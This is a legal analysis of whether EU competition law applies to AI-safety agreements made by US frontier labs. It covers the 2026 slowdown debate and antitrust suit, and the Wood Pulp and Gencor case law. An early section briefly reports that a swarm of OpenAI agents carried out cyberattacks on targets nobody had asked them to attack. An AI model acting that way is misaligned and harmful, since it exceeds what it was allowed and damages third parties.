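# EU competition jurisdiction over safety agreements among AI developers based outside the EU

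## What are non-EU AI developers agreeing on, and why might EU competition law apply?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree with one another. The European Commission investigates breaches of EU competition law and fines the companies responsible. For decades it has applied that law to companies with headquarters outside the EU, including some that also made their agreements outside the EU. The EU's courts have worked out the limits of this jurisdiction mostly in cases about physical goods such as wood pulp, platinum and computer chips.

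Artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Several of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier labs) are American, and people and businesses across Europe use their models. Suppose that some of these American labs meet in San Francisco and agree not to release any model above a certain level of capability until outside experts have checked it. No European company signs, and nobody at the meeting mentions Europe. The agreement still affects European buyers, because a hospital in Lyon that would have bought a new model in March cannot buy one from any of these labs until the autumn.

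A safety pact, as the term is used here, is any agreement or common understanding, signed or informal, that frontier labs reach with the stated purpose of reducing risks from AI. Whether EU competition law applies to a pact is a separate question from whether the pact breaks that law. Just as a driver from Ohio is subject to French speed limits in France even if she isn't speeding, a pact between US labs could come under EU law and be entirely lawful.

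### What the labs said and signed in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. His two reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, frontier labs in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

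Competition law bears on the second step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he suggested the US government mediate the labs' discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026) observes that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe. Whether EU authorities would give any weight to a US waiver is a separate question.

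Developers also have no obvious European waiver to request. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and companies have since had to judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful. The Commission can still give informal guidance on novel questions, which makes Constantin's conclusion that Europe has nobody to ask a little too strong, but such guidance falls well short of a waiver.

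Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied to Amodei the same day, writing that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would match the commitment on outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose AI company is called xAI in some reports and SpaceXAI in others, posted that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Two days after his reply, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

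On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute against agreements in restraint of trade. They argue that slower improvement makes a paid subscription worth less, and they ask for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

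The evidence in the complaint is unusual. Stan found only press reports and public statements by named executives, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the alleged deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and Fortune reported that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private coordination without an exemption. They are suing on behalf of a nationwide class, so a subscriber to the same chatbot in Germany is not included.

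The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to machines that surpass human beings, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*.) Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026) set out its terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this. The six companies also promised to meet regularly and work out shared safety standards at those meetings. The Accord adds nothing to their obligations under existing regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei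 told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Of these events, only the Accord is clearly an agreement, with a single text signed by six companies. It contains no promise to slow down or hold back a model. Competition lawyers would probably be most interested in the regular meetings, because rivals who meet to write standards can also discuss their release plans.

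Anthropic made its pledge on outside evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI then matched it. Constantin described this as two labs publicly agreeing to a common commitment. That is natural wording for a news story, but lawyers can dispute whether an exchange of public statements amounts to an agreement. The slowdown pact is so far only an allegation. Much could depend on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed in the weeks of joint work that Lehane mentioned, because shared research on evaluation methods would look very different from a shared timetable.

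By November, Amodei was placing more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had started work with Anthropic and outlined a possible law on frontier AI that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He described the steps Anthropic was already taking as "voluntary and unilateral". That wording is legally relevant because a company that really acts alone has not made an agreement with a competitor.

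### What Article 101 prohibits

The EU rule on agreements between companies is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The article appears in older judgments as Article 85 of the EEC Treaty. Article 101(1) contains the prohibition, and the Commission must establish each of its elements.

At least two *undertakings* must be involved. An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic qualifies. A parent company and the subsidiaries it controls normally count as one undertaking. Google and Google DeepMind therefore cannot make a prohibited agreement with each other, but either could make one with OpenAI.

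The undertakings must have coordinated in one of three ways. The first is an *agreement*, which requires only that they share an intention to behave in a certain way on the market. It need not be written or enforceable in court, so a gentlemen's agreement is enough, and a text that is only "morally binding" can qualify. The second is a *concerted practice*, a looser form of coordination in which rivals knowingly cooperate to avoid the uncertainty of competing, without reaching an agreement. The third is a *decision by an association of undertakings*, such as a trade body's rule or recommendation to its members. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a body of this kind in the AI industry.

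The coordination must also be capable of affecting *trade between Member States* to an appreciable degree. Wherever the companies are based, this requirement separates agreements that concern the EU as a whole from purely local ones, which member states handle under national competition law. For example, a cartel of bakers in one Portuguese town would probably not meet it.

Finally, the coordination must have as its *object or effect* the restriction of competition within the EU's internal market. An agreement restricts competition by object when it is so harmful by nature that the Commission need not prove its effects on the market. For other agreements, the Commission must prove harmful effects. Article 101(1) lists typical restrictions, including price-fixing and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording was written with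 the industries of the 1950s in mind, but a promise among AI labs to hold back a model, or to stop training one, comes close to it. Such a promise may still be lawful, for example because Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose benefits meet certain conditions.

Nothing in this list concerns where the undertakings have their headquarters or where they met. The restriction must affect competition inside the internal market, but the treaty does not specify how closely the conduct itself must be connected to the EU. The EU's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, expressly covers companies established elsewhere that place general-purpose models on the EU market. As Constantin noted, the Act has required developers of models that pose systemic risks to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents since August 2025. Article 101 has no clause covering companies established outside the EU, so the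 courts have had to supply the rule.

### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Two meanings of "jurisdiction" matter for safety agreements. *Prescriptive jurisdiction* is the power to apply one's law to conduct. *Enforcement jurisdiction* is the power to compel compliance, for example by searching an office, seizing documents or collecting a fine from someone who refuses to pay.

The Commission can have prescriptive jurisdiction over an agreement without having enforcement jurisdiction where the parties are based. If it has prescriptive jurisdiction over a pact between US labs, it can decide that the pact infringes Article 101 and impose a fine, even if everyone involved was in California. But it cannot send inspectors to search the labs' offices in San Francisco without the consent of the United States, because officials may not exercise public power on another state's soil. This limit on inspections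 does not determine whether Article 101 applies to the pact. People who say that Brussels "has no power" over an American company often have enforcement jurisdiction in mind when the dispute is about prescriptive jurisdiction.

States usually justify prescriptive jurisdiction, the authority to make law, by territory. Each state makes the law for what happens within its borders and in return leaves other states to do the same within theirs. A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, which gives the United States, but not the EU, a basis for regulating US labs.

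Territory is a simple basis for jurisdiction until conduct crosses a border. In the textbook example, a man fires a gun across a border and kills someone on the other side. Lawyers accept that both states may prosecute him, the first because the crime began there and the second because it was completed there. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, applied similar reasoning in the *Lotus* case of 1927. After a collision on the high seas, it allowed Turkey to prosecute an officer of a French ship because the victims had died aboard a Turkish one.

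Effects-based jurisdiction goes further, allowing a state to apply its law to conduct that took place wholly abroad because its economic effects were felt at home. In competition law, the doctrine goes back to *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*, in which a US appeals court considered a quota agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad. Judge Learned Hand held that US antitrust law covered such an agreement if the producers intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did affect them.

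Other governments objected to this for a long time, and the objections have some force. Unlike a physical injury, which happens in one place, a price rise or a delayed product has some effect almost everywhere. If any effect were enough for jurisdiction, every competition authority could regulate every large company's dealings, and the strictest would in practice set the rules for all. One government could also punish companies for conduct that another encourages. In 1980, British resentment of US antitrust judgments led Parliament to pass the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which prevents British courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages.

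The argument against a strictly territorial view is that it would leave some harmful agreements with no authority able to deal with them. Companies could escape a law by holding their meetings abroad. The authorities where they met would have little reason to intervene on behalf of foreign customers, and might lack the power to do so. In 1982, for example, the US Congress narrowed the Sherman Act so that it generally excludes conduct that harms only foreign markets.

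Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong and direct the local connection must be. The EU's courts have developed two tests for this connection. Under the implementation test, EU competition law applies to an agreement made abroad if the parties put it into effect in the EU. Under the qualified effects test, the law applies if the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there.

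### Four hypothetical pacts

Either test can be applied only to an agreement with definite terms, and we have none from the events of autumn 2026. The Accord is too general, and in *Buist* the existence of an agreement is in dispute. So the table below uses four hypothetical pacts, which borrow ideas from the public debate. No company is known to have signed any of them.

The parties to each pact are the same four US-based labs, which sell access to their models worldwide. European customers buy access through subscriptions to the labs' apps and through programming interfaces, which let businesses build a model into their own software. The four labs account for most of the paid use of frontier models in the EU, although they have competitors there that do not join the pacts. The US parent companies sign each pact in San Francisco. Its text applies worldwide and does not mention Europe, and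 no government has ordered or exempted it. No pact covers prices, and models already on sale stay on sale.

| Pact | Duration | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing pact | Indefinite; a lab may leave on 90 days' notice | Each lab promptly tells the others what it learns about dangerous capabilities, attacks on its models and serious incidents. The labs do not exchange prices, customer data, release dates or training plans. |
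| Common-testing pact | Two years | Before releasing a new frontier model, each lab gives the same outside evaluators access to it, and they run the same tests on it. The evaluators publish the results. Each lab then decides for itself whether and when to release. |
| Release-delay pact | Twelve months | No lab releases a model above an agreed capability threshold until the outside evaluators confirm that its safeguards meet an agreed standard. |
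| Training-pause pact | Six months | No lab trains a model with more computing power than it used for its largest model to date. Safety research and work on smaller models continue. |

The information-sharing pact is a well-defined version of the "safety conversations" for which Amodei wanted a waiver. Its list of excluded subjects matters because rivals who know one another's release dates have less reason to release quickly. The common-testing pact turns the labs' parallel pledges on outside evaluators into obligations to one another. It may delay each release, but the labs can still sell a model that has done badly in the tests.

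Under the release-delay pact they lose that freedom. A lab may have a finished model that European customers want to buy but be bound by its promise to competitors not to sell it anywhere, including Europe. Of the pacts, this one most resembles the slowdown in the *Buist* complaint, though it is far more specific than anything the plaintiffs describe.

The training-pause pact restricts the labs at an earlier stage. The four labs do all their training in data centres in the United States, and the product that Europeans would eventually have bought does not yet exist when the pause begins. Nobody can be certain how good it would have been or when it would have gone on sale. Of the four pacts, this is also the furthest from what the labs' leaders have been proposing. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development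 "both infeasible and undesirable". The six months in the table come from a March 2023 open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, which asked all AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least that long.

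## When is an agreement made abroad implemented in the EU?

The European Court of Justice made implementation a test of jurisdiction in a 1988 case about wood pulp. Its earlier approach worked only for foreign companies with subsidiaries in Europe.

### *Dyestuffs* and the foreign parent company

In 1969 the Commission fined ICI, a British chemicals group, and several other dye makers for coordinating a series of price increases. The United Kingdom had not yet joined the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. ICI argued that the Commission could not punish a company outside the Community merely because its actions had effects inside it. The European Court of Justice ruled on the case in *Imperial Chemical Industries Limited v. Commission of the European Communities* (1972), better known as *Dyestuffs*.

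Advocate General Mayras advised the Court to reject ICI's argument and accept jurisdiction over conduct with a "direct and immediate, reasonably foreseeable and substantial effect" in the Community (quoted in Gubner, *Wood Pulp*, 1990). The Court upheld the fine but did not adopt his test. ICI controlled subsidiaries inside the common market (now called the internal market) and had telexed them orders on what prices to charge. Since the subsidiaries did not set their own prices, the Court treated them and ICI as a single undertaking and attributed their conduct to ICI.

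Under the single-entity doctrine, ICI had itself acted inside the common market, so the Court did not have to decide whether effects alone would have been enough for jurisdiction. Muzumdar makes the same point about the doctrine in general in the *RMLNLU Law Review*, arguing that because of it the Court did not have to decide whether the treaty rules applied extraterritorially.

A year earlier, in *Béguelin Import Company v SAGL Import Export* (1971), the European Court of Justice had considered a distribution agreement between a party in a non-member state and a party inside the Community. It held that Article 85 (now Article 101) could still apply because the agreement operated inside the common market. Neither judgment dealt with a group of companies that were all based abroad and sold directly to European customers.

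### The pulp producers and their quarterly prices

European paper mills depended heavily on foreign suppliers for the wood pulp they made into paper. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1984* (1984), sales of bleached sulphate pulp, the best grade, were about 6.1 million tonnes in the Community in 1981, while production there was barely 0.7 million. The main suppliers were in Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland, none of which was a member state at the time. They sold to more than 800 paper manufacturers.

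The producers usually set prices a quarter at a time. A few weeks before each quarter began, they announced the new prices to customers, agents and the trade press, and competitors learned of them almost at once. From 1976 they generally quoted in US dollars, with one price for ports in north-western Europe and, for most of the period, a higher one for Mediterranean ports.

The Commission found that all the firms had announced the same prices for north-western Europe from early 1976 to mid-1977, and again from the third quarter of 1979 to the third quarter of 1981, apart from differences of a few dollars in two quarters. The producers replied that the prices customers paid differed widely from those announced. The Commission asked for proof and received more than 100,000 invoices and credit notes. It concluded from them that, with rare exceptions, only a small group of leading firms had obtained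 genuine discounts, which usually did not exceed 3%.

Identical prices can result from a secret agreement or from sellers watching one another closely. The Court left the question of which explanation was right to a second judgment, in 1993. In 1988 it decided only whether the Community had jurisdiction, and Gubner explains that for this purpose it assumed the Commission had its facts right.

*Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the European Court of Justice judgment known as *Wood Pulp*, concerned 41 producers and two trade associations. The Commission had fined 36 of these 43. According to the judgment, the Commission based its jurisdiction on the fact that all of them exported directly to buyers in the Community or did business there through branches, subsidiaries, agencies or other establishments. The coordination covered the vast majority of their sales to and in the Community, and affected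 two-thirds of total wood pulp shipments and 60% of consumption there. The Commission concluded that the effect on prices was "not only substantial but intended" and was the direct result of what the producers had agreed.

This reasoning relied largely on effects, and the producers challenged it on that ground. Finnish, American and Canadian companies, all with registered offices outside the Community, asked the Court to annul the decision. They pointed out that the Court had not adopted the effects doctrine in *Dyestuffs* but had relied on what subsidiaries did within the common market. They added that international law would in any case forbid the Community to regulate conduct abroad merely because it had economic effects within the Community.

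### Forming an agreement and implementing it

The Court dealt with the treaty in paragraphs 11 to 14 of the judgment and, separately, with international law in paragraphs 15 to 18. Commentators often quote only the paragraphs on international law.

To decide whether Article 85 applied, the Court considered where the pulp producers competed. Most of the world's pulp came from outside the Community, so the market was global. But when a Canadian and a Finnish producer each offer a low price to win an order from a German paper mill, they are competing within the common market, wherever they are based. The Court concluded that if producers agreed on the prices to charge such customers, and put that agreement into effect by selling at those prices, they restricted competition within the common market. The Commission had therefore not misjudged the territorial scope of Article 85.

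The remaining complaint was that the Commission had relied only on the economic effects of conduct abroad. In paragraph 16 of its judgment, the European Court of Justice divided an infringement of Article 85 into two elements, the formation of the agreement and its implementation. Suppose five producers meet in Montreal in January and agree to charge $500 a tonne in Europe. In April, one of them sells pulp to a mill in Hamburg at that price. The producers formed the agreement in Montreal, and the seller implemented it through the sale in Hamburg.

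If jurisdiction depended on where companies formed an agreement, they could evade the law by choosing where to meet. The Court concluded that "the decisive factor is therefore the place where it is implemented."

There is a gap in the argument at the word "therefore", because the risk of evasion justifies disregarding where the parties met but does not justify preferring implementation to effects. An effects test would prevent the same evasion, and perhaps more of it, and the Court did not explain why it chose implementation instead.

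In paragraph 17 the Court applied the test and held that the producers had implemented their pricing agreement within the common market. It was "immaterial" whether they had used subsidiaries, agents, sub-agents or branches there to make contact with buyers. As the earlier paragraphs explain, a producer competes in the common market when it tries to win orders from customers there, and it can do that by telephone from Vancouver. A subsidiary or an agent is only a means of reaching the customer. If the Court had required one, exporters could have escaped Article 85 by closing their European offices and selling direct.

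After *Wood Pulp*, the Commission no longer had to find a local subsidiary and show that the foreign parent controlled it, as it had under *Dyestuffs*.

In paragraph 18, the Court held that the territoriality principle, "as universally recognized in public international law", covered the Community's jurisdiction. It cited no authority for this. It also dismissed objections based on US law and on respect for other governments' interests.

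### Why the decision against KEA fell

One applicant, KEA (formerly the Kraft Export Association), won. KEA was an association of American pulp producers registered under the Webb-Pomerene Act, a 1918 US statute that exempts export associations from US antitrust law under certain conditions. The Commission had found that KEA infringed Article 85 by recommending prices to its members.

KEA was a non-profit body that did not manufacture, sell or distribute anything. It mainly collected and shared information about export markets. Its members in the pulp business formed a Pulp Group, which ran its own affairs and could conclude price agreements at its meetings. If the members present agreed unanimously, the agreement also bound those who were absent.

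The Court concluded from this, in paragraph 27, that KEA's price recommendations could not be distinguished from the agreements that the members of the Pulp Group made among themselves, and that KEA had "not played a separate role" in implementing those agreements. In paragraph 28 it declared the decision void as far as KEA was concerned. The individual American producers that had agreed on prices through KEA remained in the case.

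Gubner suggests that the Court regarded KEA's recommendations as non-binding. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 26, where the Court described the members' agreements as binding even on absent members. The Court's reasoning depends on who put the prices into effect, and the members did that when they sold pulp. By contrast, Finncell, the Finnish producers' joint sales organisation, sold its members' pulp in its own name and set the prices itself, and the Court did not release it from the decision.

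KEA may not have been so passive. The European Commission quoted a policy statement under which members could depart from the agreed prices only if they reported the lower offer to KEA's manager. If the manager thought that such offers endangered the price list, he had to call a meeting of the Pulp Group. A cartel needs someone to watch for members who undercut the others, and the manager's role looks much like that. The Court did not mention the manager. It also did not say that an association can never implement an agreement, and one that policed its members more actively, or negotiated with customers for them, might well have lost the case.

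### Darmon's case for an effects test

Four months before the judgment, Advocate General Marco Darmon had recommended reaching much the same result on different grounds. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon delivered on 25 May 1988*, Darmon (1988) cites sources ranging from *Lotus* and *Alcoa* to many French, British and American scholars. Gubner describes his argument in detail.

Darmon first argued that the wording of Article 85 attaches the prohibition to the place where competition is harmed. The Court had never formally adopted or rejected an effects test, and he did not regard its silence in *Dyestuffs* as a rejection. He also found support in *Walrave* (1974), a case about rules in professional cycling, in which the Court had applied Community law to legal relationships that were either entered into or took effect within the Community.

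On international law, Darmon relied on objective territoriality, the principle that lets the victim's state prosecute a cross-border shooting. Extending it to cartels requires treating the restriction of competition as part of the offence, as a death is part of a murder, and Darmon accepted this. The producers argued that a price rise is only a later consequence of an offence already complete abroad.

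Darmon did not think every effect should give a state jurisdiction. Some writers would have allowed any extraterritorial jurisdiction that a state used for legitimate purposes and did not abuse. F. A. Mann, a leading authority on the subject, wanted a connection so close and substantial that it was reasonable for the state to legislate. Others would have given jurisdiction only to the state that felt the effect more directly and substantially than any other. Darmon chose Mayras's qualified effects test from *Dyestuffs*. He thought an indirect effect on competition might be enough for an agreement to infringe Article 85, but should not be enough for jurisdiction.

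The choice between the two tests visibly mattered in *Wood Pulp* only for KEA. Both tests led to the same result for producers who sold pulp at agreed prices. Darmon would have kept the association in the case because its recommendations had helped produce the effects in the Community, even though it sold nothing there.

The Court neither accepted nor rejected his proposal. It mentioned the "effects doctrine" once, when it summarised the applicants' arguments, and then decided the case without it. The Commission had offered implementation as one answer when the Court asked it what conduct jurisdiction rested on. The Court may also have had diplomatic reasons for avoiding the doctrine, because a judgment based on conduct inside the common market gave other governments less to object to. The British government had intervened to argue that jurisdiction over KEA required a territorial connection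 with the Community, and several governments had spent years protesting against the American effects doctrine.

Scholars immediately disagreed about whether the Court had adopted the effects doctrine. Gubner believes that it did so in substance, but concedes that it never used the term, and fears that the Community could use such a broad notion of conduct for protectionist ends. Jeffrey (1991), in *The Implications of the Wood Pulp Case for the European Communities*, concludes that the judgment does not support an effects doctrine and stays within the accepted limits of international law. Jeffrey's reading is closer to the text. When answering the complaint that the Commission had relied only on repercussions, the Court pointed to the producers' sales in the common market at agreed prices, rather than replying that repercussions were sufficient.

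### *Gencor* and "mere sale"

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, interpreted the implementation test from *Wood Pulp* in a merger case, *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999). Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, an English one, planned to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. The Commission prohibited the merger in 1996. Gencor cited the test to argue that EU merger law did not extend to a transaction involving mines and refineries in South Africa.

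The General Court replied in paragraph 87 that the test supported the opposite conclusion, because under *Wood Pulp* "mere sale" within the Community is enough for implementation, wherever the sources of supply and the production plants are. The summary in Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014) adds that nobody disputed that both companies had sold in the Community before the merger and would have continued to do so.

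The "mere sale" wording changes little for ordinary price-fixing. A company that mines, refines and signs contracts abroad implements a price agreement in the EU when it sells there at the agreed price. But the wording is looser than in 1988. The pulp producers had put their agreement into effect "by selling at prices which are actually coordinated", so each sale carried out what they had agreed. Gencor and Lonrho had not yet merged, and their existing platinum sales did not carry out the merger. If "mere sale" means any sale in the EU by the companies concerned, the sale needs almost no link to the agreement.

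Reading so much into one sentence is risky. The sentence comes from the lower court, in a case about the Merger Regulation, and the judges were answering an argument about the location of mines and factories. The merger's foreseeable effects in the Community also gave them a separate ground for their conclusion on international law. The safer reading is that a sale in the EU implements an agreement if the agreement determines something about that sale, such as its price or quantity.

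### Agreements not to sell, buy or develop

All these companies sold something in Europe. But competitors can also harm customers by agreeing not to do something, and critics have long regarded this as a weakness of the implementation test. Companies that agree on a price for pulp implement the agreement where they sell the pulp, but it is much harder to say where they implement an agreement not to sell any.

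Implementation in the EU is easiest to establish when the companies limit their sales there without ending them. Suppose that the pulp producers had agreed to ship a fifth less to Europe, and that scarcity had then raised the price. This is plausible, since the evidence collected by the European Commission includes a note of a 1975 meeting at which a representative of the Swedish pulp association told a manager from a French producers' group that the Scandinavians preferred cutting production to cutting prices. The cuts would take place at mills in Sweden or Finland, but after *Gencor* the location of the mills should not matter. The producers would still be selling in the common market, in the reduced quantities they had agreed, so a court would probably find that they had implemented the agreement in the EU.

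If the producers agree to stop supplying Europe altogether, there are no longer any sales on which to base jurisdiction. Jeffrey discusses two early readings of *Wood Pulp* that lead to opposite answers in this case. A. V. Lowe took "implemented" to mean that the producers had physically acted in the Community, so a boycott that consists only of staying away would fall outside the test. N. Burrows thought that the judgment made most sense in the light of Darmon's opinion and was really based on effects, so a boycott could fall within it. Jeffrey objects that Lowe's reading cannot be reconciled with paragraph 17, where the Court treated the producers' physical presence as irrelevant. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the test covers a boycott, because the producers in paragraph 17 were at least dealing with European customers.

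The best argument for counting a boycott as implementation in the EU comes from the Court's concern about evasion. If Article 101 covered producers who overcharged European mills but not those who refused to supply them at all, companies could escape the law by making their agreement more harmful. Market-sharing is also one of the oldest forms of cartel, and it consists largely of competitors promising not to sell in one another's territories.

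One can also argue that a company performs a promise not to deliver in the place where it would otherwise have delivered. On this view, a Canadian pulp producer that turns down an order from Hamburg because of an agreement with its competitors performs that agreement in Hamburg. In *Besix v WABAG* (2002), a contract case about a promise not to do something that had no geographical limit, the Court of Justice held that such a promise has many places of performance, so no single one could determine which national court should hear the dispute. The implementation test does not require a single place. If the same reasoning applied, a company that promised not to sell anywhere in the world would perform that promise in the EU, among other places. The analogy is loose because rules on where to bring a contract claim have a different purpose.

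The Court's justification for its test weighs against these arguments. The Court based jurisdiction on territoriality by finding conduct within the common market. The failure of pulp to arrive in Hamburg looks more like the effect of a decision taken in Vancouver than conduct in Hamburg. Calling that effect "implementation" would adopt the effects doctrine under another name and without Darmon's safeguards, since nothing in paragraphs 16 to 18 requires an effect to be immediate, substantial or foreseeable. *Gencor* does not help on this point either, because it accepts "mere sale" as enough but still requires a sale.

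Agreements not to buy fit the test even less well. If American paper mills agree to stop buying pulp from a producer in Portugal, the loss falls on a seller in the EU, but the mills may not have sold anything there. The Commission could argue that the mills implement the boycott in Portugal, where they withhold their orders. That argument would depend entirely on treating an omission as taking place where its victim is. The Commission would also have to show that the boycott restricted competition within the internal market.

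An agreement not to develop a product takes effect at an even earlier stage. Suppose the pulp producers agree to abandon research on a cheaper bleaching process, close their laboratories in British Columbia, and go on selling ordinary pulp to Hamburg. Those sales are enough to implement the agreement in the EU on the broadest reading of *Gencor*, but not on the reading suggested above, because the producers would have sold the ordinary pulp anyway and have agreed nothing about its price or quantity.

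The Commission might answer that every sale now takes place without the competition that the new process would have brought, so the agreement affects what each buyer pays. But that is again a consequence of the agreement rather than its implementation. The mention of "technical development" in Article 101(1) bears on what the treaty prohibits, but it does not settle where the companies implemented their agreement. The most natural answer is that they implemented it where they closed the laboratories.

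Neither *Wood Pulp* nor *Gencor* decides any of these three cases. Under Darmon's test, a court would look at what European customers and suppliers lost, so it would not have to determine where a company's inaction takes place. In the case of the abandoned research, however, it would have to decide whether a loss that might take years to appear could count as immediate.

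## What counts as a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect?

The General Court was the first EU court to rely on the qualified effects test, applying its three criteria one by one in *Gencor*, a 1999 platinum merger case.

### The platinum merger

In the mid-1990s most platinum came from three South African suppliers. Amplats, an associate of the mining group Anglo American, was the largest. Gencor controlled Implats, and Lonrho owned most of LPD. In June 1995 Gencor and Lonrho announced that they would combine their two businesses under Implats and control it jointly, which would have left only two suppliers.

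The South African Competition Board replied in August that it had no concerns. Cedric Ryngaert suggests in a 2015 commentary for Unijuris that this was because most platinum buyers were abroad, so the South African economy stood to gain more from the merger than South African consumers would lose.

The companies also had to notify the European Commission. The Merger Regulation then covered any merger between companies with a combined worldwide turnover above ECU 5 billion, if at least two of them each had a turnover above ECU 250 million in the Community, unless each company earned more than two-thirds of its Community turnover in the same member state. (The ECU was the unit of account that the euro replaced.) Gencor and Lonrho easily met the thresholds. In April 1996 the Commission prohibited the merger because Amplats and the merged company would have formed a dominant duopoly in platinum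 and in rhodium, a related metal. The two companies could have restricted output and raised prices, and competitors and customers could have done little to stop them.

The turnover figures are a very poor measure of platinum sales. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 April 1996 declaring a concentration to be incompatible* (1997), Lonrho's total sales in the EEA were ECU 1,281 million in 1994, and Gencor's were ECU 1,164 million in 1995. Together, these exceed the ECU 2.3 billion of platinum-group metals sold worldwide in 1994. Most of the money must have come from other businesses, such as Lonrho's hotels and general trade.

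The General Court therefore considered whether the Merger Regulation covered the deal and whether public international law allowed the Community to apply it. The regulation covered the deal because the companies met its thresholds. In paragraph 90, the Court held that international law allowed the Community to apply the regulation if it was foreseeable that the merger would have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. The Court cited no authority for this test.

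The Commission had also relied on nationality, because Lonrho was an English company. *The European Commission's Extraterritorial Powers in Merger Control* (Broberg, 2000) points out that the Court did not comment on that argument. The Court's decision on international law rests on effects alone, even though one party came from a member state.

### Immediate

The Commission had written that the dominant duopoly would arise "in the medium term". Gencor argued that if dominance would begin only then, the effect was not immediate, because it depended on what the merged company and Amplats later chose to do. It also argued that if the phrase meant that dominance would have disappeared by then, the effect was temporary and therefore not substantial.

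The General Court found that the phrase unambiguously referred to the time when Russia would run out of platinum stocks. Sales from these stocks and LPD's expansion were the two main sources of competition in platinum, and the European Commission expected the Russian sales to end in about two years. Amplats and the merged company would then each have had about 40% of the market, with Russia reduced to a minor supplier.

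The Court explained how an effect two years away could be immediate by distinguishing a change in market structure from the use that companies might later make of it. It accepted that the merger would not necessarily lead to abuses straight away, since those depended on future decisions. But the merger would directly create conditions in which abuse was "not only possible but economically rational".

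The Commission's decision shows why holding back production would have been rational after the merger. LPD had the lowest costs of the South African producers and could expand cheaply. As an independent company, it had good reason to expand even if the extra platinum pushed down the price and made some of its rivals' mines unprofitable. After the merger, the same people would have owned both LPD's cheap mines and Implats' expensive ones, so expanding LPD would have hurt their own business. The merged company would also have had costs similar to Amplats'. Each could have held back production, expecting the other to do the same, without any agreement between them.

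"Immediate" in *Gencor* therefore concerns causation more than speed. Mayras had used the word similarly. *Parallel enforcement of international cartels and its impact on the proportionality* (Huizing, 2021) explains that he wanted to exclude effects felt only "at one stage removed", through economic mechanisms operating abroad. Suppose that higher platinum prices led Japanese carmakers to build fewer cars, and a German company that supplied their seats lost orders. That loss would reach Germany only through the carmakers' decisions in Japan. A higher price for platinum sold in Germany would affect buyers there directly.

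Competition between Implats and LPD would have ended as soon as they merged, but the Commission objected to the dominant duopoly, which also depended on the Russian stocks running out, and the merger would not have caused that. In effect, the Court accepted a structural change that would become seriously harmful only after a separate event, provided that the event was expected. It did not indicate how long the wait could be. Two years was acceptable in an industry where expanding a mine or redesigning a catalytic converter takes years, but ten years might not be, and a court might not accept even two if the later event were merely possible.

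### Substantial

Gencor argued that the merger concerned Europe less than other places. Between 1991 and 1995 western Europe accounted for 17% to 22% of world demand for the two metals, against 47% to 51% for Japan and 19% to 21% for North America. The merging companies' share of sales in the EEA was also relatively low.

The General Court replied that Europe's 20% share of world demand and the merged company's market share in the Community were enough for jurisdiction. The published judgment omits that market share as confidential, so the figure cannot serve as a benchmark for later cases. The Court also gave no minimum.

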